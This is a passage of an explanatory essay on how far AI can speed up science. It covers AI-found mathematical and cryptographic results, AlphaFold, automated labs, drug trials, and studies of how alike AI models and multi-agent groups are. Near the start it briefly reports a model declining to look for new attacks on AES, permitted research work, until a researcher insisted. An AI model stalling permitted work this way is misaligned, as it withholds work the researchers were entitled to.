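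The attack was easy to check because it could be run on a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours. Anthropic's second result shows that checking can take longer than having the idea, even in a field that needs no observations. The same model took a week to find a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data secret. Nobody can run this attack because it needs an impossible amount of data, so two researchers spent nearly a month making sure it was correct.

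The model at first declined to look for new attacks on AES, on the grounds that so many people had already studied the cipher. It began to make progress after a researcher insisted on something worth publishing. That demand was another short and valuable hint by Gowers's measure.

None of these discoveries needed a new observation of nature. The answers followed from definitions people had already written down, and the models found them by computation. This is strong evidence that more thinking can produce new ideas, at least in these fields. But the models had learned from centuries of human mathematics, and people had chosen the questions. None of these systems started from rules alone, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go.

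### Fifty years of protein structures

AlphaFold is the most famous scientific success of AI in a field where only an experiment can confirm the answer. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To measure this shape, researchers usually have to purify the protein, crystallize it and record how the crystals scatter X-rays. This could once take years for a single protein.

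Since 1971 researchers have deposited the structures they determine in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists 13 structures in 1976 and 28,680 in 2004. The archive held roughly 140,000 by April 2018, the cutoff for AlphaFold's training data, and passed 250,000 in early 2026. RCSB PDB, the American organisation that helps run it, estimates that replicating the archive would cost more than $23 billion, or about $90,000 per structure. At that rate, repeating the measurements available to AlphaFold would have cost around $13 billion.

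DeepMind's final training run for AlphaFold took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. At Google's public price at the time, roughly a dollar per core-hour, the run would have cost about $34,000. This leaves out salaries and the many earlier experiments, but the total is still far less than the cost of the observations AlphaFold learned from. On cost alone, AlphaFold strongly supports the view that observation is the scarce input.

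AlphaFold also relied on the sequences of related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that have changed together in related species are probably close together. According to *A practical guide to FAIR data management*, the proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly often have no known relatives or vary a great deal, as antibodies do.

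Any research group could download the archive of protein structures that DeepMind used to train AlphaFold. In the 2018 round of CASP, a contest to predict protein structures before they are published, the first version of AlphaFold scored a little under 60 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. A redesigned version, trained on only slightly more structures, scored 87 in 2020. DeepMind also used computation to produce more training data. It used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, then trained a new network on the confident predictions together with the measured structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that this considerably improved accuracy.

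Gustaf Ahdritz, Mohammed AlQuraishi and colleagues later tested how much of the archive such a program needs. They built OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold, and trained versions of it on random samples of the data. The version trained on 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the total, did about as well early in training as the version trained on all the data, but fell behind later.

The archive had reached 10,000 structures by 1999. AlphaFold's training run would have taken about a century on that year's fastest supercomputer. AlphaFold would also have worked less well on 1999's data, because the structures were less varied and biologists had read far fewer of the related sequences. Still, in the last few years before 2020, the field probably needed better algorithms and faster computers more than it needed another 100,000 structures. Those improvements would not have helped without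 the structures measured earlier.

### Robots, crystals and powders

Materials science lies between mathematics and medicine, because a computer can check some properties of a material but not all. In 2023 DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked particularly stable. In a fast loop much like those in mathematics, the system proposed a crystal, a physics simulation estimated its stability, and the result became new training data.

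Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, points out that the vast majority of GNoME's crystals were variations on known types, with one element swapped for a similar one. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the results in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. The simulation did not test whether a stable crystal would have any use, such as in a battery.

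Someone also has to make the material. The A-Lab in Berkeley automated this step, with robots that mix powders, heat them in a furnace and examine the product with X-rays. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues then re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the simulations had assumed. The robots worked quickly, but the automated check of their results was not good enough to catch the mistake.

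Biology laboratories have become faster too. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the cost of producing the protein fell by 40% compared with the previous best method. But the project involved one well-understood protein, which glows, so the machines could measure the yield directly. Djajadikerta notes that most automated laboratories can work only within a single field.

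### The wait for patients

In drug development, AI has so far changed the design of molecules more than the tests that follow. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trials of AI-discovered drugs that companies had completed by the end of 2023. In phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40–65%. In phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, four of ten succeeded, which is about average. With only ten trials, the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%. But the pattern makes sense if AI is now good at designing molecules with drug-like properties, a task for which chemists have plenty of data, and is not yet much better than people at working out what causes a disease.

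Better phase I results would save money. If the success rate in phase I rose from 50% to 87% and nothing else changed, companies would have to start about 40% fewer drugs in trials for each one approved. But each successful drug would take just as long. Insilico's lung drug, rentosertib, took about 18 months to design, and its phase III trial began about five and a half years later. If that trial and the regulators' review take another three years, the whole process will have taken about ten years. An AI that designed the molecule instantly would have shortened it by only 15%.

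### How far can intelligence work around delays?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed such delays in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with another worker or another field, and Amodei thinks we should ask the same about intelligence. He lists several things that could limit its value:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed.
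- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that being superintelligent would help them much.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and people's consent restrict what anyone can do.
- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back at first, but thinks AI will increasingly find ways around them. He predicts that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He argues that much of biology's progress comes from a few broad discoveries, many of which people could have made earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a gene-editing tool about 25 years after they first noticed it.

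Better thinking would probably have saved years in the development of CRISPR, but some of the delay was a wait for data. Japanese researchers noticed unusual repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987. In 2005 Francisco Mojica and others compared the DNA between the repeats with sequences in public databases and showed that it matched viruses. Even a brilliant AI could not have found this match in 1990, because researchers had not yet sequenced enough viral DNA. After the 2005 work, experiments on yoghurt bacteria confirmed that the system protects them against viruses, and in 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed how to aim it at a chosen piece of DNA.

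Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the limits to hold for much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three steps that move at different paces: inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through society. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

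Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that learning is slower when mistakes are dangerous. A chess program can lose a million games without hurting anyone, but a company developing self-driving cars has to start with a few cars on easy roads and expand as they prove safe, so it gets its data gradually. Similarly, nobody will let an AI try thousands of uncertain treatments on people. Reed's argument about markets has the same form, but Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the limits that society chooses to impose. Chan and colleagues add that even if vaccines could be designed faster, people would still have to make them, distribute them and give them to each person.

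Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs don't work very well. Detecting a weak effect requires a large trial. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the size of the effect divided by the standard deviation among patients. A trial requires about 400 patients per group to detect an effect of 0.2, but about 25 to detect an effect of 0.8. If AI produced much better drugs, trials of whether they work could be far smaller.

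Safety is harder to establish in a small trial. Researchers need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. A trial of any size also has to last long enough for the disease to change. So Amodei's answer works best for drugs with large, quick effects against serious illnesses, where patients and regulators will accept more risk.

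He also points to the Covid-19 vaccines as proof that institutions can move quickly. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. Vaccines usually take about ten years, and much of the time saved came from overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor if they think such delays can't be shortened. But even in an emergency, with almost unlimited money, testing took more than 100 times as long as design. The trial also finished quickly only because so many people were catching the disease.

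### Making better use of slow experiments

More intelligence can also shorten the wait, most simply by choosing better experiments. In the 1840s the statistician William Farr recorded cholera deaths across London and found that they fell with height above the Thames, which he took as evidence that bad air collected in low places. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak well but could not have inferred that a germ living in water was the cause, because nobody had recorded anything about such a germ.

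The physician John Snow was already testing the alternative. Two companies supplied water to the same streets in south London, and one of them took it from a dirtier part of the river. In 1854 Snow went from door to door to find out which company served the houses where people had died. The death rate was more than eight times as high in houses supplied with the dirtier water. The companies had in effect already run the experiment, so Snow didn't have to wait for one, and he needed no new instrument. He used his theory to work out which observation was missing from the records, then collected it. An AI that could identify such missing observations could be very useful even if it never made an experiment run faster.

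Simulation can replace some experiments. Biologists who would once have spent months measuring a protein's shape can often start from AlphaFold's prediction. This works when the underlying laws are well known and easy enough to compute, or when there is a large record of similar cases. Neither condition holds for a whole patient. AlphaFold can help a chemist fit a molecule to a protein, but it can't predict whether blocking that protein will help a patient breathe.

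Laboratories can also run experiments in parallel. A thousand one-week experiments would take 19 years in one laboratory and ten weeks in 100, provided that no experiment depends on another in the same week. Extra laboratories help much less if each experiment depends on the result of the last, and they cannot shorten a single experiment. A study of whether a drug makes mice live longer takes about three years, because that is how long mice live. The best an AI could do is find an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicts a mouse's lifespan. Researchers would have to wait for at least one set of mice to die before they knew the sign was reliable, but every study after that could be shorter.

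### Feedback, records or effort?

At least three things could explain why AI has discovered more in some fields than in others. Feedback may be faster in those fields, there may be more data to learn from, or AI companies may have tried harder. The table compares five cases.

| Field | Can a computer check the answer? | Records available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | None needed | Better than any person |
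| Mathematics | Often | Centuries of proofs | Hundreds of open problems solved in 2026 |
| Protein structure | No | About 140,000 measured shapes | Accurate for most proteins with known relatives |
| New materials | Stability only | Many known crystals, few records of failed attempts to make one | Many predictions, few proven uses |
| Whether a drug works | No | A few trials for each target, often none | About average in phase II |

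Neither fast feedback nor a large record seems necessary on its own. AlphaGo Zero succeeded without records of human games, and AlphaFold without a quick way to check its predictions. AI has done worst where it lacked both. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are evidence against the idea that AI can succeed only where checking is instant.

Effort is the hardest of the three to rule out. OpenAI describes mathematics as a particularly clear way to test reasoning, which is a good reason for an AI company to work on it even if nobody needs the theorems. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million research papers, in which scientists who used AI published more but together covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. They seem to have moved towards problems that already had plenty of data. If AI researchers do the same, some fields may look unsuitable for AI only because few people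 have tried it there. Within mathematics, that impression can change quickly. In May 2026, Litt wrote that AI had made very little difference to his field, algebraic geometry. By October, Aaronson counted algebraic geometry among the fields with astounding new results.

Companies decide where to direct their efforts partly by what an attempt costs. OpenAI's ten earlier problems suggest a cost of $200 per solution. At that rate, 4,000 attempts at open problems in mathematics would cost less than $1 million. A phase II trial typically costs $10 million or more, so 4,000 trials would cost at least $40 billion and need hundreds of thousands of patients.

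Collecting more data would be a cheaper way to separate the three explanations. Researchers could pick a field that AI companies have neglected and where experiments are slow, then build an archive like the Protein Data Bank for it, with standard measurements and the results of all failed experiments. If existing AI methods soon did well in that field, a lack of records had been holding it back. If they still did badly, researchers could give the same methods an automated laboratory and see whether faster feedback helped.

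## Can many copies of an AI supply variety?

An AI company that wants more researchers can run more copies of its model. Chan and colleagues based their estimate of 20 million AI researchers on this. But if populations invent because their members differ, a million copies that all have the same idea may invent little more than one copy would.

In Henrich's formula for how skill changes in a population, α is the loss from copying and β is the spread of results. Computers can copy a program perfectly, so α could be zero for AI agents. If all the copies also do exactly the same thing, β is zero too, and skill never changes, however many copies there are. But if they differ even slightly, a million of them gain β(0.577 + ln 1,000,000), or about 14.4β, in every round. A large population of AI agents could therefore improve quickly from small differences, as long as something can identify the best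 result.

### The case for a society of agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that AI agents will form a real society. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came more from new kinds of social organisation than from individual brains. Primates' intelligence increased with the size of their groups, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy produced institutions that could do things none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not need to know what they did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect AI to develop in the same way. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part of the problem and combine the results. The paper recommends that developers put as much effort into institutions for agents, modelled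 on courts and markets, as into the agents themselves.

Their main evidence comes from inside single models. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, collected the written reasoning of several models on 8,262 problems. Models trained specially in reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, often wrote as though several people were arguing, asking and answering questions, raising objections and changing their approach. DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to question itself in this way than DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same base without that training, after the researchers allowed for the length of the reasoning.

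The researchers then altered a small model's internal activity while it solved arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. When they strengthened a pattern that usually accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. They also trained two copies of another small model, one on dialogues and the other on monologues that covered the same problems and reached the same correct answers. After further practice, the copy trained on dialogues solved 40% of the arithmetic puzzles and the other solved about 18%.

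This is good evidence that models reason better when they question themselves, but weaker evidence that they reason as a society. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results more often, which would help someone thinking alone too. All the voices also come from one network trained on one set of texts. A person who argues both sides of a question may reason better, but doesn't learn what a second person has seen.

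Petter Holme, a network scientist, replied to Evans and his colleagues in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups can also be stupid, and takes the diminishing returns to academic research as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with the group. He suggests that collective intelligence may have brought us to our present knowledge, which we have passed on to AI, and that collective stupidity may now stop both people and agents from getting much further. Holme admits that nobody knows whether this is true, and the mathematical discoveries of 2026 count against it. But his advice to stop relying on analogies with human society is sound, because AI agents may come to resemble us less than they do now. He also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with a stake in them, and Evans and his two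 co-authors all work with Google.

### What Henrich thinks AI might lack

In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel put a very optimistic version of the idea to Henrich. He suggested that AI agents could copy everything another agent had learned, exchange it without putting it into words, and multiply without limit. Humans would look to them like the isolated Tasmanians. Henrich said he had no strong opinions on the subject, but agreed that AI "holds great potential for expanding the collective brain". He was more concerned about what such a system would leave out.

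Many innovations began as copying mistakes that happened to work better, and chance meetings carry ideas from one group to another. Henrich described research that tracked people's phones in Silicon Valley and found that companies cited each other's patents more often when their employees went to the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and bad weather also keep bringing new information into human societies. Henrich worried that a system of AIs might be "too homogeneous" and have too few shocks of this kind.

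Some innovations are also unplanned. Henrich argues that one branch of Christianity turned Europe's extended families into small, monogamous households, and that this changed how European societies worked. He isn't sure an AI would have thought of changing families in this way. Societies discovered the effects by living with the change for centuries.

Patel replied that software could try out more cultures than people can. He said that if a company like SpaceX consisted entirely of AIs, its owners could make 1,000 exact copies of it and set them to work on other hardware problems, or compare them with a team that worked differently. Henrich answered that an exact copy might fail a decade later because everything around it had changed, but keeping many variants could solve this.

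Accidents seem easier to replace than shocks. A programmer can add random errors to some copies, introduce agents to each other at random and delete the failures without hurting anyone. But a society learns something new about the world from a shock such as a pandemic, and agents can't learn about a new virus from a random number generator, even though it can make them behave differently.

### How alike are AI models?

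Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, based on real users' requests, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical answers score 1 and answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

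In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are a poor comparison, since any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So the models repeat themselves, but less than the original scores suggest. Nobody knows whether people would do better. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, they suspected that AI had written most of them.

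Shared wrong answers are better evidence that models are alike, since models can agree on a right answer just because it is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably exceed 33% too. But more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies, so combining different models may add less variety as models improve.

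*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are usually 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasts are equally accurate and their errors all have correlation ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, and a million such models are equivalent to only 1.3. Three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters, and a million are equivalent to five. Some of the correlation between the models may come from the events themselves, since a surprising result makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

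In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. But the same calculation shows how useful even crude variety can be when answers can be checked reliably, as they often can in mathematics.

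### What happens when agents work together

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, put 16 copies of an OpenAI model into Mason and Watts's game of searching a map for the most valuable point. Players had 15 turns, and each could see the results of three neighbours. Across 480 games, 7,677 of the copies' 7,680 first choices were the exact centre of the map. The instructions told each agent that it belonged to a group, but in nearly every game the 16 agents learned no more from their first turn than one agent would have.

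The researchers then added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first point at random. This raised the average score by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, more than three times as much as any difference due to who was connected to whom. The table also includes results for the people in the original experiment and for programs designed for this kind of search.

| Players | How often they copied a neighbour | Average distance apart at the end (squares) | Correlation between copying and score | Games in which the group found the peak |
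|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 10 | 0.69 | Not comparable (different maps) |
| AI agents, usual instructions | 77% | 2–3 | 0.25 | 25–54% |
| AI agents, random first choice | 86% | 2–3 | 0.42 | 62–76% |
| Specialised search programs | 74–75% | 2–3 | 0.87–0.90 | 91–99% |

The AI agents copied more than people did, but their copying had less to do with success. In Henrich's model, learners benefit from a large group because they copy the best person in it, and these agents don't seem to have done that very well. The specialised programs ended up just as close together and did much better, so agreement does no harm once a group has found the peak. The experiment used only one AI model, and a stronger one might have spread out.

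In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied a more open-ended task, in which groups of agents discussed 20 research topics and wrote more than 10,000 proposals. A score that estimates how many really different proposals a set contains matched human experts' judgments in 87% of comparisons. When groups grew from three agents to seven, the score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

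The roles that agents played made more difference. Groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.1 for variety, while groups playing experts from different fields had the lowest score, 4.7. An AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality. The experts were all the same model. An agent that plays a biologist hasn't spent years in a laboratory, so the role may change how it writes without adding new ideas.

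Groups kept more variety when agents wrote down their own ideas before the discussion, and they kept disagreeing for longer when split into subgroups. Nobody carried out the proposals, so we don't know whether the more varied sets would have led to better research. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) used a video game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Groups whose connections changed over time did better than fully connected groups. Derex and Boyd found much the same with students. A review, *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), reports that AI groups, like human ones, do best with moderate size and diversity.

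### Ways to make agents differ

Developers can make a model's choice of words more random, but Jiang and colleagues had already done this and still got similar answers. A random start worked well in the map game because any point on a map is a reasonable first guess, whereas most random changes to a research proposal would make it worse.

Different instructions help somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 subjects, and in some versions told them to write as a poet known for startling images or to avoid what most models would say. Among the answers that could be sorted by idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with these instructions. But variety rose only from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

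Mixing models may help more. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, report that two agents with different models or instructions can do as well as 16 identical ones. They explain this by counting "effective channels", or lines of reasoning that don't repeat each other. If each new channel has probability a of revealing a missing piece of evidence, K channels leave on average at most (1 − a)^K of the original uncertainty. If a is 0.5, sixteen agents that reason exactly alike count as one channel and may leave half the uncertainty, while two that reason differently leave at most a quarter. However, the models in these tests were small, and the work on correlated errors suggests that the strongest models differ less.

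Even copies of one model can differ in useful ways, as they did in the attack on HAWK. Copies can also share a discovery almost instantly. The students in Derex and Boyd's experiment did worse when everyone saw everything at once, but developers can decide when agents share. They could keep 1,000 groups apart for a month, save a copy of each, and then let them exchange results. If all the groups ended up following the same path, the developers could go back to the saved copies and try again, which isn't possible with human scientists because nobody can make them forget what a rival has published.

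### Different thoughts and different observations

Random choices, new instructions and separate discussions lead agents to reason differently about the same evidence, but they don't give agents different observations of the world. A million copies could each interpret Malthus differently without any of them visiting an island. Even models from different companies are trained on much of the same web text. Tools can provide different observations, because an agent with a microscope or access to a company's sales records can get information the others don't have.

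In mathematics, variety of reasoning may be enough, as it was for Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but in other fields the missing fact may not be in any record. Reading Farr's cholera figures a million times would not have revealed which water company served each house.

The study of 41 million papers that Djajadikerta cites suggests that AI can draw scientists towards existing records. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues represented each paper as a point, with similar papers close together, and measured how widely samples of papers spread. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But samples of AI papers spread 4.63% less widely, and papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often. This suggests that many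 researchers were working on the same topics without building on each other's work. The researchers checked several possible reasons why AI use was concentrated in some topics, and the availability of data stood out.

A 4.63% difference is small, and it compares samples, so scientists who publish three times as much could still cover more topics in total. The study also can't show that AI caused the narrowing, and most of its evidence predates modern language models. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with more novel papers. Both findings can be true, because each paper can differ from past work and still resemble the other new papers. Hao and colleagues, who include Evans, conclude that AI systems for science need more "sensory and experimental capacity" as well as the ability to think.

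Copies of one model could supply varied observations too. As Yudkowsky says, all humans have nearly the same brain, and much of the variety among us comes from what we have seen and learned. If 1,000 copies of a model worked in different laboratories, farms and hospitals, and each remembered what it saw, they would have different evidence to share. They would need instruments, or people to tell them what was happening, and they would often have to wait for results, as people do.

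Sharing what the copies learn could then undo the variety. Suppose a company trained its next model on the records of all 1,000 copies and replaced every copy with the new model on the same day. The new model could learn from every discovery, but it would also spread any mistake in its training to all 1,000 places, and the new copies would start out alike. Human societies avoid this partly by accident, because people copy each other imperfectly and generations overlap. An AI company would have to preserve some of the differences on purpose, for example by keeping some old copies in use.
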